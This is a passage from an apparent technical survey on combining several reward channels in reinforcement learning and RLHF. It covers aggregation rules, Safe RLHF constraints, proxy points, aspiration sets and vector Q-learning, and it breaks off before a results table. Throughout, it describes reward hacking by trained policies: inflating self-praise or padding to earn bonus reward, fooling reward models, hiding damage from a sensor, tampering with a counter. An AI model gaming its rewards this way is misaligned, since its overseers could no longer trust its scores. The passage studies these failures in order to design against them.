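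On chart questions, where a capable model rather than a keyword search judged the evidence, adding the evidence component reduced hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that whether the extra component helps depends on how reliable the check is. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because the two tasks differ and the model that judged the evidence in training also measured the hacking.

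Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a deliberately worthless channel by adding a bonus of 0.5 to a rubric reward whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular layout. Policies learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare for the policy to discover in the time available. On HealthBench, a model that started at 42.8 rose to 47.4 when trained without a bonus but fell to 36.1 when trained with the bonus for self-praise.

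The policies learned some of these hacks much sooner than others. On an instruction-following task, hacking began around step 116 for the favoured words and step 478 for self-praise. Early in training, answers with the favoured words were about as likely to succeed as other answers, whereas self-praise was more common in failures. When a shortcut often appears in good answers, rewarding those answers also reinforces the shortcut.

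These results support the claim that any added channel can be exploited, but not the conclusion that fewer channels are safer. The answer check removed far more hacking than the keyword search added. A single score is not safe either. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a Llama model on overall scores from GPT-5, and its answers became a third longer. Some channels, such as ODIN's length head, add no new target because they only help to train the reward model and the policy never earns points from them.

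### Testing a proposed channel

A designer can test a new channel before training by scoring a dozen or more of the starting model's answers to each of several hundred prompts. If all the answers to a prompt get the same score, the channel provides no training signal for that prompt to a method that compares the answers with one another. But variation alone does not make a channel valuable. When Yang and colleagues gave more weight to the rubric items on which answers varied most, the policy ended up worse than with the ordinary weights. A channel whose scores do not vary before training may still be a useful safeguard against behaviour that has not yet appeared, and the designer can test it on answers written to break the rule.

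The next step is to try to earn a high score without doing the task, for example by submitting an answer to a different question, a template of headings, a list of keywords or a stock disclaimer. The designer can also ask the model to satisfy the channel and see how often it succeeds. Wang, Hao and colleagues did this with their four irrelevant features. The model produced the favoured words, blessings and self-praise at least 95% of the time but the required layout only 66% of the time, and the layout hack also spread more slowly in training. If an answer that skips the task earns credit by meeting one part of a compound item, splitting the item may fix this.

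A channel may also duplicate one already in the reward. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a successor to HelpSteer, overall helpfulness has a correlation of 0.94 with correctness but only 0.06 with verbosity. Rewarding both correctness and helpfulness therefore comes close to counting one quality twice. Reading the answers on which two such channels disagree can show whether both are useful. They are if the disagreements reflect a real difference, but if the disagreements are only errors, the channels measure the same quality and should share one weight.

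Finally, the designer should check whether the channel penalises the shortcuts that policies are known to take. Suppose padding an answer with extra claims raises its existing reward by 1 point, and the new channel deducts 1 point for each unsupported statement. If a typical padded answer contains three more unsupported statements than the original, the channel needs a weight above one third for padding to lower the total reward. At that weight, a good answer with one unsupported statement loses more than a third of a point, which may rank it below a vaguer answer that makes no claims. If no weight stops the padding without penalising good answers too heavily, the designer needs a more precise channel.

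## Choosing the rule that combines the channels

Even when every channel is accurate, the aggregation rule can decide which behaviour training reinforces. Suppose a language model writes three answers to the same prompt:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | |
| Safety | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | |
| Brevity | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | |
| Equal sum | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | A |
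| Lowest score | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | B |
| Safety at least 0.5, then correctness | fails | 0.6 | 0.7 | C |

No answer is a Pareto improvement on another, so the choice depends entirely on the rule.

The rule also determines which hacks earn reward. Suppose the policy finds a trick that adds a point to A's brevity score without improving the answer. The sum rises by a point, but the other two rules still reject A because its safety score remains 0.2. If the trick adds a point to A's safety score instead, A wins under all three rules. A minimum or a threshold leaves each channel as easy to hack as before, but it concentrates the reward for hacking on the lowest channel or the one with the threshold, which helps if that channel is the hardest to hack.

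### Weighted sums

A weighted sum scores an answer as w₁v₁ + … + w_dv_d, where v₁ to v_d are the channel scores. It makes each trade-off explicit. In the example, with weights of 1 on correctness and brevity, A scores highest when the weight on safety is below 1.33, C when it is between 1.33 and 3, and B when it is above 3.

The typical failure is that a policy learns to inflate its score on one channel enough to make up for neglecting everything else. This is possible because an extra point on a channel is worth the same however high the score already is. The remaining rules limit this failure in different ways.

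### The lowest score and softer versions of it

Taking the minimum, min(v₁, …, v_d), removes the incentive to inflate a score that is already high, but it also removes the incentive for some real improvements. Raising B's correctness from 0.6 to 1.0 would not raise its reward, because its safety and brevity would still be 0.6.

As with ensembles of reward models, taking the minimum across channels requires scores on a common scale. Subtracting 0.5 from every brevity score doesn't change the ranking by sum, but the lowest scores become 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.3 for C, so the minimum rule now picks C.

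With many channels, a strict minimum can prevent a system from acting at all. The rule scores each action by its worst effect on any channel, so if doing nothing scores zero, almost any action scores lower. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas call this "decision paralysis" in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*. They suggest that the system ask a person for help when the rule rejects an action that a plain sum would have chosen and no other plan is available.

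Two compromises come from work on fairness between people. Vamplew and colleagues describe how to use them when each channel stands for one person's interests, but the formulas work for any channels with comparable scores:

- The *generalised Gini* rule sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A scores 0.57, B 0.60 and C 0.62.
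- *Nash welfare* is the geometric mean, (v₁ × … × v_d)^(1/d). It gives A 0.56, B 0.60 and C 0.65.

Both rules pick C. Nash welfare has the advantage that multiplying all scores on one channel by the same positive number does not change the ranking, so the designer does not have to decide how to scale the channels relative to each other. But it needs positive scores, which reward models often do not give.

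A *soft minimum* has an adjustable degree of caution, c:

−(1/c) ln(e^(−cv₁) + … + e^(−cv_d)).

The rule ranks answers almost as an equal sum does when c is small, and almost as the minimum does when c is large. In the example, it picks A at c = 0.1, C at c = 1 and B at c = 10. The designer now has to choose c instead of the weights, and that choice can still make any of the three answers win.

### Strict priorities and thresholds

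A strict priority for safety picks B. Strict priorities cannot, in general, be expressed as a single scalar reward. In practice, they also give the lower-ranked channels almost no influence, because reward models give scores with many decimal places and two answers almost never tie.

A *thresholded* priority fixes this by ignoring safety differences above a chosen level t. It ranks answers by min(v_safety, t) and breaks ties by correctness. With t = 0.5, B and C both score 0.5 on safety, so C wins on correctness. Gating is a similar rule that gives credit on one channel only when another meets its requirement.

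The policy then gets no extra reward for exceeding the threshold. If making answers safer makes them less correct, the policy's answers will cluster just above 0.5, where small measurement errors matter most. Suppose the safety model overrates C by 0.05. C's true safety is 0.45, so the rule should have rejected it. Training reinforces such answers along with those that are safe enough. A designer can set the threshold higher to leave a margin, but needs to know roughly how large the errors are.

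### Diminishing returns

Another way to stop one channel from dominating is to make each extra point worth less than the one before. The designer passes every channel through a curved function f and adds the results:

U = f(c₁x₁) + … + f(c_dx_d),

where x₁ to x_d are the raw scores and c₁ to c_d set their scales. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas tested several such functions. Their main proposal treats gains and losses differently:

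f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

The rule's behaviour depends heavily on the scale of each channel. A gain of 3 adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the total, while a loss of 3 subtracts e³ − 1, or 19.1. To make up for that loss, another channel would have to gain about 194 million, so at this scale the rule comes close to giving strict priority to avoiding losses. But if the designer measures the loss in units 100 times larger, it becomes 0.03 and subtracts only about 0.03, which a gain of 3 outweighs.

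Smith and colleagues compared their functions with a thresholded priority in four small grid environments that Vamplew, Foale, Dazeley and Bignold had designed in 2021 to test whether agents avoid unnecessary damage. Each agent had one channel for performance and one, called alignment, for its effect on the surroundings:

- In two environments, the agent delivers bottles. It can carry two at a time, but then risks dropping one at each step. In one version it can pick up a dropped bottle, and in the other the bottle breaks.
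- In another, it has to move a box out of its way. The short route pushes the box into a corner, from which it cannot be retrieved.
- In the last, it can take a detour of 10 moves or go through doors, which takes 6 moves if it leaves them open and 8 if it closes them. The designers wanted it to close them.

The thresholded agent first tried to reach an adequate alignment score, then maximised performance. By the end of training, it did about as well as the agents with curved functions, so the comparison mainly concerns mistakes during learning. Smith and colleagues ran every environment at its original scale and with one channel multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. Their main proposal had a higher average score than the thresholded agent in 23 of the 36 combinations of environment and scale. At the original scale, its clearest lead was with breakable bottles, where it scored 5.57 and the thresholded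 agent scored 2.55.

Changing the scale of the rewards had much larger effects than that. Multiplying the performance reward by 100 in the breakable-bottles task reduced the score of a simpler function, 1 − e^(−x) throughout, from 4.61 to −16.27. That function is nearly flat above 1, so larger gains barely increase its value. In the box task, dividing the alignment reward by 10 left every agent at about −15, although three of the five had scored about 11 at the original scale.

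These environments test trade-offs rather than reward hacking, because the alignment channel recorded the damage accurately. An agent that hid a broken bottle from that channel would have avoided the penalty under every rule.

Bounded rewards for language models give diminishing returns as the reward model's score rises. Wang and colleagues list bounding and reshaping among the ways to keep strong optimisation from exploiting small errors. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes one such method, PAR, which replaces the score r with σ(r − r₀), the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring the answer to a reference answer with score r₀. An answer that scores 3 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.95, and one 6 points above gets 0.998, so the policy gains little from inflating a high score further. But a policy that fools the reward model into scoring an answer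 3 points above the reference still gets nearly the full reward, so the bound limits extreme exploitation more than moderate exploitation.

### Constraints that adjust their own weight

A constraint maximises one channel while keeping the average of another within a limit. The usual way to enforce it is with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight that changes during training. If J_R is the average reward, J_C the average cost and d the limit on cost, the policy maximises

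J_R − λ(J_C − d).

The multiplier λ rises when the average cost is above d and falls, but never below zero, when the cost is under d. At each moment the policy still maximises a weighted sum, but the designer chooses the limit d instead of the weight λ.

This gives a different result from a threshold on each answer. Suppose we maximise correctness while keeping average safety at 0.5 or above. Correctness and safety add up to 1.2 for all three answers, so A has the highest combined reward when λ is below 1, and B has the highest when λ is above 1. The policy starts with A, whose safety is too low, so λ rises past 1 and the policy switches to B. Safety is then higher than required, so λ falls and the policy returns to A. Over a long run, it gives A a quarter of the time, which makes average safety 0.5. C, the answer that the threshold selected, never has a higher combined reward than both A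 and B. A KL penalty would smooth out the swings, but the policy could still sometimes give the unsafe answer.

Because of these swings, standard guarantees for this kind of training often cover only the average of all the policies it passes through, while a developer deploys the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves that the final policy converges under an "optimistic" update for problems that set minimum levels on several objectives.

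Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method to language-model training in *Safe RLHF* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Raters compared pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and safety labels trained a cost model, which gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

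Raters agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%). After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. The constraint was not the only cause of these improvements, because each round used new data and, from the second round on, researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

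A comparison with fixed weights is more informative about the rule. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than the adjustable multiplier did.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Because this was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they constrained the average cost instead. Nine harmless answers with a cost of −1 can then offset one harmful answer with a cost of 8, since the average is −0.1. A policy could therefore meet the limit by making its harmless answers more cautious while still giving some harmful ones.

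Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found other problems in the cost model. It gave a high cost to a suggestion to call a locksmith and to a refusal that described the request as "dangerous and unethical", apparently because of the words they contained. If a cost model reacts to words, a policy can lower its cost by avoiding those words instead of avoiding harm. Pandit and colleagues also point out that five answers to a prompt yield ten pairwise comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. A safe answer may then receive an unsafe score only because the others were safer.

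They trained a classifier on safe and unsafe labels instead, and replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

J_R − λ max(0, J_C − d).

Extra caution below the limit no longer increases the objective. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most R_max/λ, because beyond that the penalty would be larger than any possible gain in reward. Human judges preferred the resulting model to models trained with existing methods in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

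It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. Dai and colleagues had also tried a safety classifier as the cost signal, but it reduced harm much less than their combined cost model. The newer classifier may therefore have succeeded because its training data was carefully selected. The new penalty still applies to the average cost, so very cautious answers can still offset harmful ones.

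Other successors change what the constraint guarantees or when it applies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires high statistical confidence that the trained model meets the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost during text generation. These guarantees concern the measured cost, so they depend on the cost model's accuracy. Constraints can also fail when the channels are accurate. In some 2026 tests, neither a Lagrange multiplier nor taking the minimum across channels stopped an easy reward from displacing the main one.

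### Stopping where a channel stops being useful

A limit can also apply to a desirable quality, when a very high score is more likely to reflect an error than a better answer. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *proxy point* for the score beyond which higher proxy scores are associated with lower quality. Its method raises each channel's score to that point and no further.

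They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One channel measured how closely the wording of the model's reply matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other automatic measures of text quality stood in for the true objective. When they trained on either channel alone, this average rose at first and then fell.

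Moskovitz and colleagues found that the two channels interacted. When they fitted a surface that predicted quality from both scores together, its peak was not at the levels they had found for each score separately. Targets taken from the joint peak worked better than the separate ones.

They then compared several ways to use the targets θ₁ and θ₂:

| Objective | Result |
|---|---|
| Maximise a fixed weighted sum, with a KL penalty | Lower quality than the best methods |
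| Maximise the weighted sum, with each score at most θ | Lower quality than the best methods, probably because training was less stable |
| Stay close to the original model, with each score at least θ | Among the two best |
| Stay close to the original model, with each score equal to θ | Best by a small margin at the end |

In the last version, the weight on a channel can become negative. Once the channel's score passes its target, a further increase lowers the reward, so training pushes the score back down towards the target. This version was also more stable than the weighted sum when training lasted three times as long as the run Moskovitz and colleagues had tuned it for.

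The targets have to be fairly accurate. Setting both 10% lower made quality level off too early, and setting them 10% higher let the policy exploit the channels. Finding the right levels also requires at least occasional access to the true objective. Moskovitz and colleagues could query their stand-in for that objective as often as they liked, and they used the same stand-in to compare the methods. Human judges would make each query more expensive and the estimated proxy points less precise. To make the search less expensive, Moskovitz and colleagues developed a version that finds the targets during a single run.

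*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a single learned reward model. It estimated the proxy point several times and used the most conservative value, which protects against setting the target too high but gives up some improvement.

### Set points

Biological needs often have a target instead of a direction. A person needs enough water, but too much is dangerous, and the body works to keep the level within a range. This is *homeostasis*, and Roland Pihlakas, one of the researchers behind the soft-maximin experiments, has proposed it as a model for AI objectives. A simple version of the reward is

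−[(x₁ − t₁)² + … + (x_d − t_d)²],

where t₁ to t_d are the targets. Squaring makes one large deviation worse than several small ones. A deviation of 4 on one channel costs 16, while deviations of 2 on two channels cost 8 in total. The system therefore works on whichever need is furthest from its target.

Set points suit qualities that can be excessive, such as an answer's length and formality, or a room's temperature. An answer cannot be too correct, so set points do not suit correctness itself, but they can suit a *measured* correctness score. This is why the best version of the capping method resembles homeostasis.

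A set point limits how much a policy can gain from one channel, since the best possible deviation is zero. It does not necessarily limit the effort the policy puts into reaching zero. A system rewarded for having exactly 100 paperclips can always raise the probability that it has 100 by counting again or by building stronger defences around them. Other channels, for energy use or side effects, can make this extra effort not worthwhile, provided that they detect the energy it uses or the side effects it causes. The system could also tamper with the counter so that it reads 100.

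### Aiming for a region instead of a maximum

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, go further and drop maximisation from the main task. Jobst Heitzig, a co-author, is a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The designer specifies an *aspiration set*, a region of acceptable average totals, and the system has to land anywhere inside it. Their example is buying ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. If o, a and c are the totals for oranges, apples and cost, the region is

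{(o, a, c): o ≥ 0, a ≥ 0, c ≤ o + a = 10}.

Seven oranges and three apples for nine euros would be as acceptable as ten apples for eight.

The method needs a model of the environment, from which it calculates the totals that each action could still lead to. With a single channel, it works like this. Suppose the target is an average total of 6. The system provisionally chooses an action by any criterion it likes, and finds that the average total would then be between 8 and 10. It balances this with another action that could lead to between 2 and 5. Taking the first action with probability 1/3 and aiming for 8 afterwards, or the second with probability 2/3 and aiming for 5, gives

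8 × 1/3 + 5 × 2/3 = 6.

At the next step, the method adjusts its target for the reward it has already received and repeats the procedure. With d channels, it tracks d + 1 reference policies whose average totals enclose part of the target region. For two channels, these totals are the corners of a triangle. If any policy can reach the region, suitable reference policies exist, and the method is certain to reach the region on average.

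Many policies satisfy the aspiration, so the system can choose among them for safety. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep outcomes predictable, stay close to a trusted default policy, or avoid states from which the system could cause great disorder. They advise against maximising these criteria too, and recommend choosing at random, with higher probabilities for safer actions. They reason that a random adequate action is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way, whereas maximisation selects for unusual actions.

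A policy that only has to reach an adequate score gains nothing from finding a trick that produces a record score. The other rules mostly leave that incentive in place. But the policy may still use a trick if it is the easiest way to reach the target region, or just one of many ways. For example, a cleaning robot with a target of zero recorded breakages can meet it by sweeping shards under the rug.

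The guarantee also applies only to averages. Suppose the aspiration in the three-answer example is to average at least 0.7 for correctness, 0.5 for safety and 0.6 for brevity. A policy that gives A a quarter of the time and B otherwise averages 0.7, 0.5 and 0.675, so it meets the aspiration even though a quarter of its answers are unsafe. Dima and colleagues suggest also limiting how much the totals vary.

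Their proof covers environments with a finite number of states, known probabilities and no way to return to an earlier state. They report encouraging preliminary experiments with a learned version for one channel, but did not measure whether it reduces hacking.

### Whether language models keep several needs in balance

A designer might hope to skip the aggregation rule by describing the needs to a capable language model and letting it balance them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026), in *BioBlue*, tested this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. At each of 100 steps, the model read its instructions, the full history of its actions and the latest rewards, with a separate number for each channel. It then replied with the amounts to consume or harvest. Each model made ten attempts at each task:

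- *One need*: keep a single level near its target despite random changes. Both models mostly succeeded.
- *Two needs*: do the same for two independent levels. Both models sometimes drove one level far past its target.
- *Two stores with diminishing returns*: divide up to ten units per step between them. Both models tended to put everything into one store. A hint to keep the stores balanced helped, but did not eliminate the problem.
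- *A renewable resource*: harvest without exhausting it. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, and GPT-4o mini too little.

The failures often began after many sensible steps. In one attempt at the two-needs task, GPT-4o mini added ever larger amounts to the second level. At step 99 it added 325 units, which earned 325 points for consumption. By then the level was 10,984 above its target of 100, and the penalty for that step was 109,840 points.

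In one attempt at the two-stores task, Claude 3.5 Haiku raised one store from 110 to 1,076 and the other only from 120 to 154. Under the reward formula, this earned about 254 points for harvesting over the whole run, compared with about 337 for an even division. The imbalance penalty at the last step alone was 460.

The models lost reward under every reasonable way of combining the channels, so this was not reward hacking. The behaviour shows that displaying the rewards separately does not ensure that a model will use them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied the pattern of their own earlier actions, fallen back on a habit of maximising, or learned to neglect some objectives because developers had trained them on weighted sums.

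The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. The rewards were text in a prompt and did not update the models, so the results show how two trained models behaved, not what training on a reward vector would do. The models succeeded with one need, so they probably understood targets. Removing the earlier actions from the prompt would test the copying explanation, since the tasks do not require the history. To test the effect of weighted sums, researchers would have to train copies of the same model under different aggregation rules and give them the same tasks.

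## Learning values and policies from a reward vector

The models in Pihlakas and Kuriakose's tests received their rewards as text and did not learn from them. An agent that trains on a reward vector can keep a separate prediction for each channel and combine the predictions only when it chooses an action.

### One prediction per channel

Many reinforcement learning methods estimate an *action value*, Q(s,a), which is the average return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In *Q-learning*, the agent corrects this estimate after every step. If it receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the update is

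Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)].

Each update moves the estimate towards a target, r + γ max Q(s′,a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. This relation between the value of one step and the value of the next is called the Bellman equation. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the target.

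With a reward vector, the agent stores one value per channel. Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, give the update for channel i as

Qᵢ(s,a) ← Qᵢ(s,a) + α[rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′,a*) − Qᵢ(s,a)].

Each channel uses only its own reward and its own estimates, but all channels must use the same next action, a*. Because vectors have no "highest value", the agent chooses a* by applying the aggregation rule to the actions' value vectors in s′.

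Suppose the cleaning robot earns (1, 0) on its way into the hall. From there it can enter the kitchen or the bedroom, whose stored values for tidiness and breakages are (8, −2) and (5, 0). With a weight of 1 on each channel, the kitchen scores 6 and the bedroom 5, so the target for the step into the hall uses the kitchen's values. With no discounting, that target is (1, 0) + (8, −2) = (9, −2). If the best next action were chosen separately for each channel, the target would be (9, 0), which combines the kitchen's tidiness value with the bedroom's breakage value, even though no single action achieves both.

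The update learns values from the reward in each channel, whether or not that reward is accurate. If the camera misses shards under the rug, the estimated breakage value of sweeping them there approaches zero, and further training only reinforces the error.

### Changing the weights after training

If the household doubles the weight on breakages, the kitchen is worth 8 − 4 = 4 and the bedroom is still worth 5. The robot switches to the bedroom without relearning anything. Reweighting is useful when a designer discovers that a policy is gaming a channel, because lowering that channel's weight takes effect at once. It does not help with a quality that had no channel, because the agent has no stored values for it.

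However, the stored values are accurate only if the robot follows the old policy afterwards. The kitchen's (8, −2) is what the robot gets if it rushes once it is inside. Suppose that working carefully there would earn (5.5, 0). Under the old weights, this was worth 5.5, compared with 6 for rushing, but under the new ones it is the best option. The stored value of entering the kitchen still reflects rushing and is now 4, so the robot chooses the bedroom. It will find the better plan only if it explores the kitchen again.

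Re-weighting the values still has a guarantee. According to a classic theorem of Richard Bellman's, an agent that always picks the best action by the values of its old policy does at least as well as that policy. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to a library of old policies. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of each step,

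r(s,a,s′) = **φ**(s,a,s′) · **w**,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The value of a policy π then splits in the same way:

Q^π(s,a) = **ψ**^π(s,a) · **w**, where **ψ**^π(s,a) = E[**φ**₁ + γ**φ**₂ + γ²**φ**₃ + …].

Here **φ**₁ is the feature vector of the first step, **φ**₂ is that of the second, and E denotes the average under π. The vector **ψ**^π contains the *successor features*, which are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy will collect. If the features are the reward channels, the successor features are the same vector values as before, and the update above learns them.

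When the weights change, the agent recalculates the value of every action under every policy in its library and takes the highest-valued action. If the robot also has the values of an old policy that was careful everywhere, it calculates a value of 5.5 for the kitchen and makes the right choice. Barreto and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the library if the stored values are exact. If each stored value is within ε of the truth, the resulting policy can be worse by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that is 2 points, four times the robot's gain from the better plan.

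An agent can also learn successor features from a single reward by finding features that explain it. Hayes and colleagues object that when a designer adds several measurements into one reward and has the agent infer the parts, the addition discards information and the agent recovers only some of it. They recommend giving the agent the separate measurements from the start.

### One learner per need

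Barreto and colleagues compare changing the weights to hunger and thirst, which alter how much an animal wants food or water. In their reply to Silver and colleagues, Vamplew and colleagues argue that animals learn from several reward signals. Evolution selects only for reproduction, but animals pursue food, water, company and relief from pain as separate goals. Even salt produces several signals, which come from taste receptors, the gut and detectors of the blood's concentration.

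A sceptic might propose that the brain has a single reward signal, carried by the chemical dopamine or by activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. But the brain releases dopamine when a reward is better than expected, so dopamine signals an error in prediction rather than the reward itself. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex does appear to represent the values of different goods on a common scale. Vamplew and colleagues reply that these relative values change with the animal's condition, since the region assigns food a higher value when the animal is hungry.

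This is good evidence that brains measure needs separately. It is weaker evidence against a single reward, because a scalar reward can also depend on hunger if hunger is part of the state. The salt example is the most relevant to reward hacking, because a substance that only tasted salty would trigger the taste signal without changing the blood detectors' readings, much as counting the vases reveals that one is broken even when its shards are under the rug.

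Some artificial agents also have one learner per channel. *Relationship Explainable Multi-objective Optimization Via Vector Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan and Cao, 2019) describes an earlier design with a separate Q-learning network for each objective. Each network also outputs a weight, which sets how much the agent counts that network's value estimates at that moment. In Zhan and Cao's own design, one network chooses the actions and several others, called *critics*, each predict the return on one objective. The agent also learns how much progress on one objective helps or hinders the others.

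An independent learner that assumes it will control every later action never has to relearn when the weights change, because its predictions do not depend on them. However, adding up such predictions produces the impossible (9, 0) in the earlier example. Critics that all evaluate the same policy avoid this error, but must learn again whenever the policy changes.

### One policy, many policies or one adjustable policy

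If the designer knows the priorities and does not expect them to change, the agent needs only one policy. With a weighted sum, the usual proofs that Q-learning finds the best policy still apply. Other rules can reach compromises that no weights select. For example, the *Chebyshev* rule uses an ideal score for each channel and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. For the three policies with returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and an ideal of (10, 10), the largest shortfalls are 10, 10 and 6, so the rule picks the compromise. Van Moffaert and Nowé note that the proofs no longer hold for this rule, although it often works well in practice.

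If the priorities are unknown, the agent can learn a set of policies and let someone choose later. The simplest way is to train with many different weights, but many of the runs will produce the same policy. *Optimistic linear support* instead picks the weights at which a new policy could improve most on the existing ones. Suppose the agent has found policies worth (8, −2) and (5, 0). They tie when the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, with a score of 2 each, so the next training run uses those weights. If it finds a policy worth (7, −0.5), which scores 2.5, that policy joins the set and creates two new ties to test. If it finds nothing better than 2, no policy beats both of the existing ones at any weights between the ones that produced them. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) combines this search with successor features, so that the policies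 found also serve as a library.

The result is a *convex coverage set*, which contains a best policy for every possible choice of weights. It leaves out compromise policies that aren't best under any weights, but these aren't needed if only average returns matter and the agent may choose randomly between policies in the set.

Van Moffaert and Nowé's *Pareto Q-learning* finds those compromises too. It stores a set of vectors for each action instead of a single vector. Suppose a step earns (1, 0) and leads to a state whose actions offer (8, −2), (5, 0) and (4, −1). The agent discards (4, −1), because (5, 0) is better on both channels, and adds the reward to the others, which gives the set {(9, −2), (6, 0)}. Each vector stands for a different plan. To follow one, the agent has to remember which vector it is pursuing and find the matching one at every step. Van Moffaert and Nowé made this possible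 by storing the average immediate reward separately from the set of future returns. But the sets can grow very large, and in 2021 Hayes and colleagues reported that such methods mostly worked only in problems small enough to list every state in a table.

A neural network can instead take the weights as an extra input and learn a policy for all of them at once. In most of these methods, as Park and Sung (2025) describe in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, the agent draws random weights at the start of each episode, acts on them and learns vector values Q(s,a,**w**). Afterwards a user can enter any weights without retraining, but a hack may appear only at some of them. A policy that behaves well with equal weights may hide shards under the rug when a user raises the weight on breakages, so testing it at one setting is not enough.

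### When the rule is not a weighted sum

With most rules other than a weighted sum, the agent has to include its running total of each reward in the state. For example, if the rule allows one breakage and otherwise maximises tidiness, a robot in the kitchen should rush and accept one breakage if it has broken nothing so far, but take care if it has already broken a vase.

Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the state must also include the time step if rewards are discounted. Two agents can reach the same room with the same reward totals after different numbers of steps, and the one that arrives later should give future rewards less weight relative to those totals.

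Even with this information, an average vector can mislead the agent. Vamplew and colleagues tested the rule

U = 2v₁ − v₂v₃,

where v₂ and v₃ are never positive. One can think of v₁ as performance and of the other two channels as kinds of damage that are worst in combination. The agent chose between two actions:

| Action | Return | U |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1), equally likely | 9 in both cases |
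| Certain | (8, −3, −3) | 7 |

If every outcome counts separately, the uncertain action is better. But the agent stores its average return, (7, −3, −3), for which U is only 5, so the certain action looks better. Vamplew and colleagues ran 100 trials at each of many settings. At learning rates up to 0.7, all but one trial ended with the wrong action. Very high rates sometimes worked, presumably because the stored vector then stays close to the latest outcome instead of the average. Vamplew and colleagues doubt that such rates would work in harder problems.

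This mistake can also occur when the environment is deterministic. In another test, an early choice led to a state where one action always gave (7, −1, −5) and another always gave (7, −5, −1). Since the two were equally good, the agent picked between them at random, and its estimates for the early choice drifted towards the misleading average. Always breaking ties in the same way prevented the wrong result in almost 30% of all trials, but errors remained because the action the agent rated best also changed as its estimates improved.

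Rules that apply to average returns, as opposed to single outcomes, fail for a different reason. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, studied a small problem called Space Traders. A ship flies from planet A to planet B and back, and on each leg it can take one of three routes:

| Route | Chance of success | Time out | Time back |
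|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 6 | 8 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |

The agent has to succeed in at least 88% of journeys and otherwise be as fast as possible. The best policy is to fly out directly and return indirectly, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average, counting journeys that fail early. Standard vector Q-learning found this policy in only 1 of 20 runs. It usually learned the reverse, flying out indirectly and returning directly, which is equally safe but takes 19.9 units.

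This happens because the agent chooses its route home using only its stored values for planet B. From there, the direct route succeeds 90% of the time, which meets the requirement, and it is faster than the indirect route, so the agent plans to take it whatever happened on the way out. Flying directly both ways would succeed only 81% of the time, so the agent concludes that it must fly out indirectly. To do better, it would have to account for the journeys that never reached planet B, which those values leave out.

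Ding and colleagues tried three remedies. They also ran every method with a learning rate that fell gradually to zero, so that a few lucky or unlucky journeys late in training could not change the result. The table gives the number of runs out of 20 that found the best policy:

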